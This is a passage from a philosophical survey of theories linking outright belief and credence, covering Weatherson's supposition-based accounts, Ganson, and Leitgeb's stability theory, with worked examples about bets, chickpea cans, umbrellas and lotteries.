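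Both sides can agree that Stella takes it for granted that steel is stronger before the offer, allows for the possibility that it isn't during the offer, and takes it for granted again afterwards. She has the belief throughout if a belief is a standing feature of her mind, as it is for people who think of beliefs as stored representations, but she lacks it while she considers the bet if believing something means having ruled out the alternative. Weatherson's verdict fits this strong notion of belief better, because someone who declines a bet because of the chance that steel is weaker has not ruled that chance out. His verdict also seems a little less strange given that Stella still thinks it overwhelmingly probable that steel is stronger.

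### Ganson's exception clause and the stubborn believer

Weatherson's 2024 theory takes its structure from Ganson, who first says what belief is in normal cases and then makes an exception for unusual ones. In 2008 she suggested that believing p requires being willing to act as if p in all or most circumstances. Her exception is that a person doesn't count as believing p in circumstances where they aren't confident enough to act that way. Stella is willing to rely on the strength of steel in nearly every situation, so she normally has the belief, but she doesn't count as having it when she considers the bet.

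Ross and Schroeder group Ganson's view with Weatherson's 2005 definition as a reduction of belief to credence. Ganson objects that she takes enough confidence to be necessary for belief, not sufficient. On her view, belief also depends on whether the person is actually willing to act as if p, not on whether doing so would be rational. Her character Worry-Wart is confident enough that it would be rational to act as if p, but can't bring herself to do it. Another character, Devil-May-Care, isn't confident enough for it to be rational, but acts as if p anyway. Ganson says that if either of them believes p, it is Devil-May-Care.

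If that is right, raising the stakes removes a belief only when the person becomes less willing to rely on it. Weatherson makes the same point with a man he calls Stubbie, who uses a Melbourne street directory for everything, even hiking, although it omits many trails and shows hardly any hills. Stubbie also takes ordinary facts for granted whatever the odds, and Weatherson says that he really does believe them, though irrationally. Similarly, Anisa still believes that the battle was in 1415 while she plays Blue-True, but she should have switched to thinking it merely probable.

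Weatherson's view has changed substantially since 2005. He now says that Anisa's belief became irrational because her interests changed, although her evidence did not. So he accepts at least some of the pragmatic encroachment that his 2005 definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

He still thinks that interests help to determine what most people believe, but he is much less sure of this than of most claims in his book. His doubt comes from a second story about Stubbie, in which the prize for naming the date of a battle is $50,000. The shock makes Stubbie reconsider, and he concludes that the date is only probable. Here the stakes merely cause a change of belief, as a loud noise might.

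Weatherson thinks ordinary people are different, because their changes in belief are predictable, unemotional and easy to reverse. These differences don't seem to show that the stakes do more than cause the change. The narrowing of a person's pupils in bright light is also predictable, unemotional and reversible, but the light is only its cause. If the same is true of beliefs, a high-stakes bet can make someone stop believing something without being part of what her belief consists in.

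### Recent alternatives

Quanbeck and Worsnip want to explain the train cases without letting stakes affect justification. They describe two football fans, Liam and Noel, who both have a rational credence of 0.9 that Manchester City will beat Norwich City. Liam cares more about having true beliefs and believes that City will win. Noel cares more about avoiding false ones and suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither is making a mistake. On their view, evidence can permit a belief without requiring it, and practical considerations can then determine which permitted attitude a person ought to have, all things considered. In both train cases, the traveller's evidence would permit her to believe that the train stops at Foxboro, but she ought to suspend judgement when her career is at stake.

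This avoids a problem for pragmatic encroachment, which must explain why the consequences of missing a train can affect justification when a bribe to believe something can't. The view also gives a different result for Stella, whose evidence about steel is presumably strong enough to require belief. The bet therefore gives her no permission to suspend judgement, and she should keep her belief but decline the bet. But this works only if a person can believe something without relying on it in the decision she faces, so Weatherson would object to it just as he objects to Ross and Schroeder.

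Double-checking presents a similar difficulty for Weatherson himself. In Jessica Brown's example, a surgeon has prepared to remove a patient's diseased left kidney and looks at the chart once more before operating. Brown says the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased and is still right to check. Ganson would say that until she checks, the surgeon believes only that it is probably the left one. Weatherson agrees with Brown. He compares the surgeon to a court that excludes some evidence, since an inquirer can have good reasons not to use everything they know. If the surgeon did rely on her knowledge, nobody could criticise her on the grounds that it might be false.

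Friedman asks why the surgeon keeps her knowledge when Anisa loses hers. Both have good evidence and a safer option, and the surgeon has much more to lose. Friedman also questions Weatherson's claim that simply wondering about something can take away knowledge. Suppose Anisa wonders, outside any game, how likely it is that her history book is right about Agincourt. She shouldn't reason that the book says 1415, and the battle was in 1415, so the book is right. Weatherson concludes that while she is investigating this, she doesn't know the date. But she has nothing to gain or lose, so the formula about odds can't explain why. Whether she knows the date seems to depend on which question she is asking.

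## From unchanged preferences to unchanged answers

The 2005 definition makes a person's beliefs depend on which options she prefers. In his 2024 book, Weatherson makes beliefs depend on which questions interest her and how she answers them. He gives five main reasons for the change, several of which came from critics.

### Problems with the 2005 definition

If Nadia believes the shop is open when it is closed, she is mistaken, however good her evidence was. The same is true if she guesses that it is open, even if guessing was sensible. But if she only hopes that it is open, she is unlucky but hasn't made a mistake.

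Ross and Schroeder objected that the 2005 definition can't explain why false beliefs are incorrect. Nadia's credence of 0.95 that the shop was open left some chance that it was closed, so finding it closed doesn't show that her credence was a mistake. There is also nothing mistaken about having preferences that stay the same when she supposes that the shop is open. If her belief consists only of this credence and these preferences, it is unclear what she got wrong. Inaccuracy doesn't explain the error, because any credence above zero in a falsehood is inaccurate to some degree, even a credence of 0.2, whereas a belief is simply correct or incorrect. Weatherson accepts the objection and concludes that belief doesn't reduce to credence in the simple way he had proposed.

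The definition also gives people beliefs they obviously lack. Weatherson imagines relaxing by a stream with no decisions to make. He has a credence of 2/3 that the next die he rolls will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. His preferences stay the same when he supposes that it will, and his credence is above 1/2, the threshold Weatherson required to deal with cases like Caesar's breakfast. So he believes it on the 2005 definition, even though he knows there is a one in three chance of a 5 or a 6. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would not help, because the same problem would arise with a twenty-sided die.

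The 2005 definition implies that people with many options have fewer beliefs than they really do. Suppose that Anisa, who had to choose between betting on a sentence about arithmetic and betting on one about Agincourt, can instead win $100 by naming the first American woman to win an Olympic gold medal. She knows that it was Margaret Abbott. She still prefers the arithmetic bet to the Agincourt bet, but would lose that preference if she supposed that the battle was in 1415. So the definition implies that she doesn't believe the battle was in 1415, even though she will take the $100 and has no need to compare the other two bets.

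A similar problem arises when David is shopping for a can of chickpeas and sees two that are equally easy to reach. He assumes that neither has expired. If each has a 0.001 chance of having expired, independently of the other, and a good can has a utility of 10 for him and an expired one 0, then each choice has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so he doesn't mind which he takes. If he supposes that the left can is good, the expected utility of taking it rises to 10, while that of taking the right one stays at 9.99. The supposition gives him a preference he didn't have, so by the 2005 definition he doesn't believe that the left can is good. For the same reason, he doesn't believe that the right one is.

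Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, shows that things get stranger if one can is slightly further away. Suppose that reaching for the far can costs David 0.004:

| What David supposes | Utility of the near can | Utility of the far can |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.99 | 9.986 |
| The near can is good | 10 | 9.986 |
| The far can is good | 9.99 | 9.996 |
| Both cans are good | 10 | 9.996 |

He prefers the near can in every row except the third. If belief depended only on whether each supposition changed this preference, he would believe that the near can is good but not that the far one is, although his evidence about them is the same. He would also believe that both are good. The 2005 definition adds further suppositions to avoid that last result, but it does so by taking away more of his beliefs. Adam Zweber and, separately, Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne raised this kind of objection. It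 is serious because people often choose between nearly identical things, for example when they shop at a supermarket.

The remaining problem concerns supposition itself, which the 2005 definition treats as conditionalising. Thony Gillies imagines that he has lost some marbles and knows only that exactly one of them, the red or the yellow, is in a box. His statement "If Yellow isn't in the box, the Red must be" seems right. But the probability that the red marble *must* be in the box is zero, since for all he knows the yellow one is there instead. Conditionalising can't raise a probability of zero, so it stays zero conditional on the yellow marble's not being there. Supposing that the yellow marble isn't there instead removes the possibilities in which it is, and in all those that remain, the red marble is in the box.

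Weatherson concludes that even a credence of 1 may be too little for belief. Suppose Anisa has to bet on either "two plus two equals four" or "thirteen times seventeen equals 221". Both are truths of arithmetic, so standard probability theory gives them a probability of 1, and the two bets have the same expected utility. Weatherson still thinks she should bet on the first, which is easier. But if she takes it as given that thirteen times seventeen is 221, she has no reason to prefer the first. Her answer about which bet is better therefore changes when she supposes something to which she already gives a credence of 1. The argument depends on the disputed claim that a proposition can have a probability of 1 while its falsehood remains a possibility to worry about.

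### Sully and Mack

The new theory starts from an example about reasoning. Sully, a fan of the Boston Red Sox, remembers happily that they won baseball's World Series in 2004. At the start of a new season, someone offers him one of two bets for free. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year. Bet B pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. He thinks of his choice like this:

| | Red Sox win this year | Red Sox don't win this year |
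|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $50 | $0 |
| Bet B | $60 | $0 |

Bet B might do better than bet A and can't do worse, so Sully takes bet B. He doesn't need to know how likely the Red Sox are to win this year. Decision theorists say that bet B weakly dominates bet A.

His friend Mack has the same memory but wonders whether the year was 2005 rather than 2004. Suppose he is 95% sure it was 2004 and thinks the Red Sox have a 10% chance this year. Bet A is then worth 0.1 × $50 = $5 to him, and bet B is worth at least 0.95 × 0.1 × $60 = $5.70, so he also takes bet B.

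Sully and Mack make the same choices, but Weatherson thinks they reason in two quite different ways, and that neither is a simplified version of the other. Sully's table has no column for the possibility that some other team won in 2004, though if pressed he would agree that bet A might do better if he had misremembered the year. Mack includes this possibility and gives it a low probability.

Weatherson says a person takes a proposition p as given in a decision when she treats one option as dominating another because of a table in which p is true in every column. His first condition on belief, which he calls Given, is that a person believes p only if there is some possible decision in which she is disposed to take p as given.

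This requires only a single decision, which can be an unlikely one, such as Sully's choice about a free bet from a stranger. But it is demanding in another way, because p must be true in every column, not just false in none. Tables leave most things open. Neither of Sully's columns settles what he will have for lunch tomorrow, so he isn't taking anything about his lunch as given.

Given deals with the die, because there is no decision in which Weatherson would leave out the possibility of a 5 or a 6. It also distinguishes between propositions that have the same credence. Weatherson believes that the Florida Marlins won the World Series in 2003, and he would use this if he were counting how many National League teams won it in that decade. He could be equally confident that a certain lottery ticket will lose without believing it, because he isn't disposed to reason from it. In 2005 he thought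 that credences and circumstances together determine what someone believes. He now thinks it also matters which propositions they are disposed to reason from. This could also help with Buchak's bus case, if people are willing to take an eyewitness's report as given but not a conclusion from statistics.

Weatherson isn't sure whether anyone could take a proposition as given purely because it is so probable. His example is the claim that when a certain very large number is divided by a million, the remainder is not 537. He doesn't know whether anyone making a decision would ignore the possibility of 537 altogether, rather than just treat it as extremely unlikely. He thinks this question has the same answer as whether anyone could believe outright, on such grounds, that the remainder isn't 537.

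The condition also helps explain why false beliefs are incorrect. If Nadia takes it as given that the shop is open, but it is closed, none of the columns in her table describes her actual situation. Her reasoning supported only the claim that going is better if one of those columns is right, but she concluded simply that going is better. That was a mistake even if the walk did her no harm. Weatherson adds that it is the same mistake to leave out a possibility that might have been true but happens not to be. On this account, there is usually something wrong with believing a truth one doesn't know, as well as with believing a falsehood.

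### The same answer for the same reasons

Satisfying Given can't be enough for belief. Suppose Erwin has read about Agincourt, and someone offers him the bet that Chamari declined, which risks the future of humanity for a baby's moment of joy. He declines because the battle might not have been in 1415. He still satisfies Given, because he would take the date as given in ordinary decisions. If that were enough for belief, his refusal would be incoherent, by the same argument as in Stella's case. But his refusal is coherent, so Weatherson needs a further condition for belief that Erwin does not meet while he is considering the bet.

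He finds one by asking Erwin an easier question, "How many full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt?" Erwin thinks the battle was in 1415, a bit over six hundred years ago, so he answers six. Now suppose the question is, "If the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, how many full centuries have passed since then?" Erwin again answers six for the same reasons, except that he no longer has to supply the date himself.

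In such a conditional question, the "if" means that the person answering should take the condition as given. When a colleague tells a doctor what to do if her patient has hepatitis, the advice is about what to do once hepatitis is settled. It doesn't apply to every patient who in fact has hepatitis, because if the symptoms are confusing, it might be better to run more tests first.

The obvious principle is that someone who believes p will answer any question Q and the question "If p, Q?" in the same way. But Erwin's answer about whether to take the bet is no, and his answer to the same question, given that the battle was in 1415, is yes. Nearly everybody would agree with him, including people who have never heard of the bet, so by this principle nobody has ever believed that the battle was in 1415. Weatherson therefore restricts the principle to questions that the person is currently interested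 in. He calls the result Relevant Conditional Questions:

A person believes p only if, for every question Q she is currently interested in, she is disposed to answer Q and "If p, Q?" in the same way.

Erwin believes that the battle was in 1415 while he is counting centuries, but not while he is considering the bet. He can believe it again when he stops considering the bet. An occasional slip doesn't matter, because the condition concerns what he is disposed to do. For example, he might not notice that the date bears on some question until the words "if the battle was in 1415" remind him of it.

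Answering two questions "in the same way" means giving the same answer for the same reasons. Weatherson answers "two" when asked what one plus one is, and also when asked for the largest whole number n for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. He doesn't answer these questions in the same way, because he can see why the first answer is true but relies almost entirely on mathematicians for the second. To believe p, a person must have the same reasons for her answers to Q and "If p, Q?", except that p may itself be one of her reasons for answering Q. Her reasons here include both what justifies her answer and what causes her to give it.

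The requirement about reasons replaces the extra suppositions of the 2005 definition. Margit had to choose between two historical claims for which she had equally good evidence, and she didn't mind which she chose, whether or not she supposed that both were true. Weatherson now considers why she doesn't mind. Without the supposition, the reason is that her evidence for each claim is equally good. If three books had supported one claim and only one book the other, she would have had a preference. On the supposition that both are true, her answer doesn't depend on the evidence. She gives the same answer for different reasons, so she doesn't believe the conjunction.

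The case of Renzi, who was choosing between trains, is also no longer a problem. Supposing that the scanner will accept his ticket reduces the probability of two of his four possibilities to zero. He was interested in how probable each possibility was, so the supposition changes some of his answers even though he still takes the express. Weatherson can now agree with Ross and Schroeder that Renzi doesn't believe that the scanner will accept his ticket.

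Morten, who preferred to bet on simple arithmetic rather than on a conjunction of two historical claims, no longer has to lose both beliefs. Weatherson now says that Morten may take either claim for granted, but not both, because he would then have no reason to avoid the conjunction. Weatherson compares him to a professor who may turn down either of two requests for work, but not both. So if Morten thinks, "The first claim is true, but the second might not be," he can keep his belief in the first. If he is worried about both, he believes neither. What he believes depends on how he reasons, although his choice is the same in each case.

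This is what Weatherson means by saying that belief concerns the inputs to deliberation. If people were perfectly rational, we could often work out from their choices what they had taken as given. But people make mistakes. Nadia might take it as given that the shop is open, muddle the rest of her reasoning, and stay at home. Her choice would suggest that she doubted whether the shop was open, even though she didn't. The new definition is better for this reason, but it makes beliefs harder to detect. An observer can see that Sully and Mack both take bet B. To find out which of them believes that the Red Sox won in 2004, she would have to know how each decided, and people's reports of their own reasoning are not always reliable.

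### Back to the chickpeas

The new condition doesn't help David if he is asking which can has the highest expected utility. Supposing that the left can is good would change his answer, so he wouldn't believe that it is good. Weatherson accepts this, but he thinks shoppers are normally asking what to do, which is a different question. A person looking at a shelf of eggs may know that many cartons are equally good and still not know which to buy. She settles this by taking one, without judging it better than the others. Similarly, someone who asks where to get good coffee usually wants the name of one café, not a complete list.

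But David could still decide what to do by comparing expected utilities, and then the problem would return. Weatherson argues that he shouldn't. No two cans are exactly alike. One has a tiny dent or a slightly more faded label, which makes it very slightly more likely to have gone off. If David had to maximise expected utility, he could almost never take whichever can he liked, but obviously he can. Finding the best can would also take more effort than it was worth. So David takes the nearest can that isn't badly damaged. He is more careful with milk and eggs. He checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. If he is sensibly ignoring the risk that the chickpeas have expired, he will reason the same way when he supposes that they haven't.

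Economists have a standard objection to theories of this kind. Working out how much effort a decision deserves also takes effort, so a person would have to decide how much effort to spend on that, and so on forever. Weatherson replies that David doesn't have to work this out, as long as his habits match the best policy for someone with his limitations. Ross and Schroeder similarly argued that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some propositions as true.

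It isn't always rational to ignore small risks. Weatherson discusses a man choosing among several ten-dollar notes, each with a small chance of being counterfeit. Normally he can take any of them. But if one is made of a new plastic that nobody has learned to forge, he should take that one, and then he doesn't know that the others are genuine. The difference seems to be that he can now avoid the risk with almost no thought. That would also explain why Anisa can't rationally ignore the chance that her history book is wrong, since the safe answer is written on the board in front of her.

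### Are the two conditions enough?

Weatherson claims that the conditions Given and Relevant Conditional Questions are each necessary for belief and, very roughly, sufficient together. He also requires that the subject be the kind of thing that can have beliefs, and that p be something it could have beliefs about. He takes no position on whether animals qualify. He doesn't claim to have reduced belief to anything else, because taking an interest in a question and having a reason for an answer are themselves states that are about something.

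This makes the new theory less ambitious than the old one, but it handles examples like Block's lookup-table machine better. The machine's answers are as stable as Aunt Bertha's, but nothing in it corresponds to her reasons. Excluding the machine for lacking reasons requires an account of what it takes to answer for a reason. The two conditions assume such an account but don't provide it.

Simplifying assumptions are a harder case. When Weatherson reads about a proposed minimum price for alcohol, he predicts its effects with the simple supply and demand graphs from introductory textbooks. He wouldn't use them for a change in the minimum wage, because he thinks they don't work there. Many philosophers would say he accepts the simple model for some purposes without ever believing it. He thinks instead that much of what people call acceptance is belief that is very sensitive to changes in interests.

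Ganson used simplifying assumptions to argue against Ross and Schroeder, and her point seems to apply here too. Suppose a physicist is calculating how long a block will take to slide down a polished ramp, and treats the ramp as frictionless. She would take this as given in some possible decision. If friction makes no difference to the questions she is currently interested in, she also answers them the same way whether or not she supposes that the ramp is frictionless. The two conditions then imply that she believes the ramp is frictionless. When a student asks whether it really is, she says no, and by Relevant Conditional Questions she has stopped believing it. It is much more natural to say that she knew all along that the ramp had some friction. Weatherson's explanation of why false beliefs are incorrect makes the problem worse, because it implies that she made a mistake by using an assumption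 she had good reason to use.

Ganson would avoid this result by also requiring a fairly high level of confidence. This requirement seems right for the physicist, but it brings back the question of how high the level should be, which the definitions based on supposition were supposed to make unnecessary.

### What counts as taking an interest

On this view, what a person believes depends heavily on which questions they are interested in, and Weatherson doesn't limit these to practical ones. If Anisa were only daydreaming about the game with the two sentences, she should still think that it would be better to bet on the arithmetic, for the same reasons as if she were playing. So she would lose her belief about Agincourt while daydreaming too. A person can also be interested in a question without putting it into words. In Weatherson's example, a cat can wonder where a mouse is hiding.

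The precision of a question matters too. Two people may both wonder when tonight's baseball game starts, but one will be satisfied with "seven" and the other wants to know the exact minute. Weatherson counts these as two questions, and thinks that a person can take fewer things for granted when she tries to answer the more precise one. He warns that the theory will seem to imply that people have too few beliefs if we attribute unrealistically precise questions to them.

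This is reasonable, but he gives no general test of when someone has begun to take an interest in a question. Anisa keeps her belief about Agincourt when she answers the question about the Olympics, because she isn't interested in whether the arithmetical claim is a better bet than the claim about the battle. But she has a settled preference between them, and she could explain it at once if asked. Similarly, David might say that he is looking for "the best can", and it is hard to know whether he means the one with the highest expected utility or just one that will do. If we decide such cases by first asking whether the person still has the belief, we can't use the condition to find out what she believes.

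Questions about probability are especially awkward. Suppose Nadia is walking to the shop, taking it as given that it is open, and a friend asks her exactly how likely that is. She thinks about it and says 95%. If she supposed that the shop was open, she would say 100%. She is now interested in a question that she would answer differently on that supposition, so on this definition she no longer believes that the shop is open, even though her plans haven't changed and she keeps walking. Asking whether she made a mistake in forming the belief would have the same effect, and Weatherson says this is true of most people and most of their beliefs.

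Weatherson regards the result about probability as an advantage. It is odd to reason, "The probability that the shop is open is exactly 95%, so it is open," and his theory explains why. If Nadia is thinking about the exact probability, she isn't in a position to draw the conclusion. But Nadia doesn't reason this way. She was already relying on the shop being open when her friend asked, and she still is for the purpose of her walk.

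When her friend changes the subject, she can go back to believing that the shop is open without learning anything new. Crispin Wright makes a related objection about knowledge. He finds it absurd that someone could gain knowledge just because a matter has become less important to them. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Changes* that evidence isn't the only thing that affects knowledge. He imagines Charlotte buying an accurate history book in a second-hand shop. The shop also has a copy with a misprint, which she would have bought if she had walked in from the other direction. Plausibly, she doesn't know what she reads in her copy, because she was lucky not to buy the other one. This is a good reply to Wright, but it doesn't help with belief, because Charlotte's luck doesn't affect what she believes.

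Another possibility is that, for the purpose of her walk but not for the purpose of answering her friend, Nadia believes that the shop is open. Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer, and Weatherson notes that his own picture is close to Seth Yalcin's, on which belief is more like an atlas than a single map. Someone with an atlas can use one page to plan a walk and another to answer a question about probabilities. Relevant Conditional Questions rules this out, because it implies that Nadia lacks the belief if even one question of current interest gets a different answer. Making belief relative to a question would describe her better, but then there would often be no answer to whether she simply believes that the shop is open.

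## Belief as probability that stays high under supposition

Weatherson has Nadia suppose that the shop is open and checks whether her preferences or answers change, whereas Hannes Leitgeb, in his stability theory, has her suppose other things and checks whether it stays probable that the shop is open.

Leitgeb's aim also differs from Weatherson's. In *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, Leitgeb (2012) assumes that people have both outright beliefs and credences, sees no obvious way to reduce one to the other, and asks which beliefs a rational person can combine with which credences. If Nadia breaks his rules, she still has her beliefs but is irrational, whereas if she fails Weatherson's test, she doesn't have the belief at all. So a muddled person who believes something while failing the test is a counterexample to Weatherson but not to Leitgeb.

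Leitgeb wants to keep three claims about a rational person: her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them; her credences obey the laws of probability; and she believes a proposition exactly when her credence in it reaches some threshold above 1/2, which is the Lockean thesis. The lottery paradox seems to show that these claims conflict for any threshold below 1. But the paradox relies on a threshold fixed independently of her credences, and Leitgeb lets the threshold depend on them.

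### Stable propositions

Suppose Nadia has lost her umbrella. She has a credence of 0.4 that it is at the office, 0.3 that it is at the café, 0.2 that it is in the library and 0.1 that it is on the bus. Leitgeb defines stability, which he calls P-stability, as follows:

X is P-stable if and only if Pr(X | Y) > 1/2 for every Y that is consistent with X and has positive probability.

The proposition that the umbrella is not on the bus has probability 0.9. The supposition that lowers this probability the most is that the umbrella is either in the library or on the bus, because this leaves only the least probable place where the proposition is true and the one place where it is false. Even then the probability is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so the proposition is P-stable.

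P-stability is easier to check if every possibility has positive probability. A proposition is then P-stable exactly when each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all those in which it is false combined. The proposition that the umbrella is at the office, the café or the library passes, because each of those places is more probable than the bus. The proposition that it is at the office or the café fails, because the café has a probability of 0.3, the same as the library and the bus combined. If Nadia supposes that the umbrella isn't at the office, the probability that it is at the office or the café falls to exactly 1/2. The only other P-stable proposition is that the umbrella is in one of the four places, which she is certain of.

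### Why stability makes conjunction safe

If Nadia's threshold is 0.9, she believes that the umbrella isn't on the bus, plus whatever she is certain of, and she believes every conjunction of these beliefs. If it is 0.8, she also believes that the umbrella isn't in the library. But her credence that it is in neither place is only 0.7, so she doesn't believe that conjunction.

The first threshold works because it is the probability of a P-stable proposition, X. If another proposition is false in one of the possibilities where X is true, its probability is at most 1 minus the probability of that possibility. That possibility is more probable than everything outside X combined, so the other proposition's probability is below Pr(X) and doesn't reach the threshold. So everything Nadia believes is true in all the possibilities where X is true. Any conjunction of her beliefs is also true in all of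 them, so it reaches the threshold too.

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose that Nadia's beliefs are closed under conjunction, that X is the strongest thing she believes, and that her threshold is Pr(X). If X weren't P-stable, some possibility in X would be no more probable than everything outside X. The probability that this possibility doesn't obtain would then be at least Pr(X), so she would believe that it doesn't. Combining that belief with X would give her a belief stronger than X, which contradicts the assumption. Leitgeb proves more generally that logical closure, the laws of probability and the Lockean thesis hold together exactly when the strongest thing a person believes is P-stable.

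This result doesn't settle what Nadia should believe. She could believe that the umbrella isn't on the bus, or believe only what she is certain of. Leitgeb gives an example with seven possibilities and six P-stable propositions, whose probabilities range from 0.54 to 1. According to Staffel's *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, Leitgeb at first said that the strongest P-stable proposition sets the threshold, as Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen do in their version of the theory. In later work he lets the choice depend on the person's interests, what she is paying attention to and what is at stake. The later view seems better, because someone with a credence of 0.54 in a proposition has hardly ruled out that it is false.

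### The Humean thesis

Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, sums up his view as the claim that rational belief corresponds to a stably high degree of belief. The name refers to David Hume, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, thought that an idea someone believes is steadier than other ideas as well as more vivid. The thesis says that a rational person's beliefs and credences satisfy this condition for some number r that is at least 1/2:

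She believes X if and only if Pr(X | Y) > r for every Y that she does not disbelieve.

Disbelieving something means believing its negation. As before, Y must have a positive probability. Belief appears on both sides of the condition, so the condition can't define belief in terms of credence.

The probability of X has to stay high only under suppositions that the person hasn't ruled out, which aren't always the ones consistent with X. For example, suppose Nadia has credence 0.6 that the umbrella is at the office, 0.3 that it is at the café and 0.1 that it is on the bus, and she believes that it is at the office. She then also believes that it is at the office or on the bus. This weaker proposition isn't P-stable, because its probability falls to 0.25 on the supposition that the umbrella isn't at the office. But Nadia has already ruled out that supposition, so it doesn't count, and only her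 strongest belief, that the umbrella is at the office, has to be P-stable.

Leitgeb points to Brian Skyrms's work on resilience in the 1970s as a forerunner. A probability is resilient if it changes very little when one conditionalises on other propositions. An example of Staffel's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for a related point, shows how resilience differs from high probability. Suppose someone draws marbles from a huge jar. After twenty draws, nineteen of them black, she is 95% confident that the last marble she draws will be black. After a million draws, 900,000 of them black, she is only 90% confident. But supposing that the next ten marbles are red would greatly reduce her confidence in the first case and hardly affect it in the second. Leitgeb's requirement is close to resilience, but it allows a probability to change by any amount as long as it stays above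 r.

Another argument for the thesis is based on how people revise their beliefs. Suppose Nadia, with her original four credences, rings the office and the café and learns that neither has her umbrella. This is consistent with her belief that it isn't on the bus. On the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, a person who learns something consistent with her beliefs should keep them all and add what she has learned. Nadia should therefore conclude that the umbrella is in the library. But with a fixed threshold of 0.9, she would give up her belief about the bus, because its probability is now only 0.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Leitgeb's proof that anyone who follows all the AGM rules, and believes only what has a probability above r on her evidence, must satisfy the Humean thesis for that r.

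How convincing this is depends on whether Nadia should keep her belief. The two phone calls ruled out the most likely places and tripled the probability of the bus, so it would be sensible for her to start taking that possibility seriously. Leitgeb can avoid the result by setting r at 0.75, because her belief about the bus then fails the test from the beginning. But a higher r also means fewer beliefs.

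Leitgeb applies the theory to a case from the history of astronomy that Dorling described in 1979. Observations of the moon's motion conflicted with Newtonian mechanics combined with the assumption that tidal friction is negligible. In Dorling's model, an astronomer who takes the observations into account has a credence of about 0.9 in the relevant part of the mechanics and 0.003 in the assumption. With r at 0.75, Leitgeb's theory lets the astronomer believe the mechanics and disbelieve the assumption. Dorling made up the exact numbers to simplify the calculation and didn't want his conclusions to depend on them. The case illustrates well why outright belief is useful, since astronomers can argue about which assumption to reject without agreeing on exact credences.

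### Dividing the possibilities more finely

Suppose Nadia now remembers that the library has two floors. She thinks the umbrella is equally likely to be on either, so she splits the library's 0.2 into 0.1 for upstairs and 0.1 for downstairs. She has learned nothing about the bus, but each floor is only as probable as the bus, so the proposition that the umbrella isn't on the bus is no longer P-stable. If she supposes that it is either upstairs in the library or on the bus, the probability that it isn't on the bus is exactly 1/2. The only P-stable proposition left is the one she is certain of, that the umbrella is in one of these places.

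Breaking the exact tie between the floors does not solve the problem. If their probabilities are 0.11 and 0.09, there is again an uncertain proposition that is P-stable, and Nadia may now believe that the umbrella isn't downstairs in the library. But she still may not believe that it isn't on the bus. It is hard to see why thinking about the library's layout should have this effect.

Staffel gives an example in which the extra detail has no connection with the subject at all. Someone has these credences:

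| | q is true | q is false |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| p is false | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Her credence in p is 0.76. The least probable possibility in which p is true has a probability of 0.32, which is more than the 0.24 total for the possibilities in which p is false, so p is P-stable. She then considers how an unrelated coin landed. This splits every possibility into two equally probable ones, so the least probable one in which p is true now has a probability of 0.16. That is less than 0.24, so p is no longer P-stable and she may no longer believe p.

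If a belief must keep a high probability under supposition, someone can lose any belief short of certainty by considering enough coin tosses. Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.95 that the shop is open. If she also considers five tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the shop is open and all five land heads is 0.95/32, or about 0.03. On the supposition that either this is the case or the shop is closed, the probability that the shop is open is only about 0.37. Nobody would ever learn only that one of these two things is true, so it is doubtful that a reasonable belief has to survive supposing it. Skyrms's idea avoids this problem if we restrict it to suppositions about evidence that someone might actually get.

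Leitgeb accepts that what a person may believe depends on which possibilities she distinguishes. As Staffel explains, people often don't need to pay attention to every detail, so they treat many situations as one. Weatherson likewise thinks that people have different beliefs when they are interested in different questions. If Nadia only wants to know whether to ring the bus company, she can reasonably treat the library as a single place. This explains how she can believe that the umbrella isn't on the bus, but not why she should stop believing it when she notices the floors.

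The rival theory of Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly also depends on how people divide the possibilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their rule, a person rules out any possibility that is much less probable than the most probable one. Suppose that Nadia rules out anything less than a third as probable as the office. She rules out the bus and keeps the library. If she then divides the library into its two floors, each is only a quarter as probable as the office, so she rules out both and concludes that the umbrella isn't in the library. Leitgeb's theory made the more cautious error of taking a belief away from her, while this one gives her a belief that she has no reason to hold.

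### Lotteries and buses

If Nadia has a ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery and treats each ticket as a separate possibility, she is not permitted to believe that hers will lose. If she supposes that either her ticket or one particular other ticket will win, the probability that hers will lose falls to 1/2, however large the lottery is. Withholding the belief avoids the lottery paradox, and Leitgeb thinks it makes good sense because her credences give her no hint about which ticket will win.

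If she distinguishes only between her own ticket winning and some other ticket winning, the probability that hers will lose is 0.999 and stable, so she may believe that it will lose. There is still no paradox, because she isn't considering the other tickets one by one. But many philosophers think it is irrational to believe outright that a ticket will lose just because the odds are so long. Staffel suggests that Leitgeb could reply that some ways of dividing the possibilities are more natural than others, and that in a lottery it is more natural to consider each ticket separately.

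This reply also gives the verdicts that Buchak wanted in the bus case. When the only evidence is that the blue company runs 90% of the buses, Staffel treats the case as a lottery with 100 buses, each with a probability of 0.01 of having hit the car. If we suppose that it was either one particular blue bus or one particular red bus, the probability that it was blue falls to 1/2, so nobody may believe that it was blue. With an eyewitness, it is more natural to consider just two possibilities, a blue bus and a red one. The probability of 0.9 is then stable, and a person may believe the witness.

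But they depend on the buses being equally likely culprits. Staffel imagines a lottery with six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Since 0.3 is more than the last four chances combined, the proposition that one of the first two tickets will win is P-stable. The owner of the third ticket may therefore believe that it will lose, although it has an 11% chance of winning. In the fair lottery, even a 0.1% chance of winning was too high for that belief. Staffel then replaces the tickets with six people who went to a football match, one of whom jumped the fence without paying. If statistics about where fence-jumpers tend to sit produce the same six probabilities, we may believe that the four least likely culprits are innocent. Buchak thought that just this kind of evidence was insufficient for belief.

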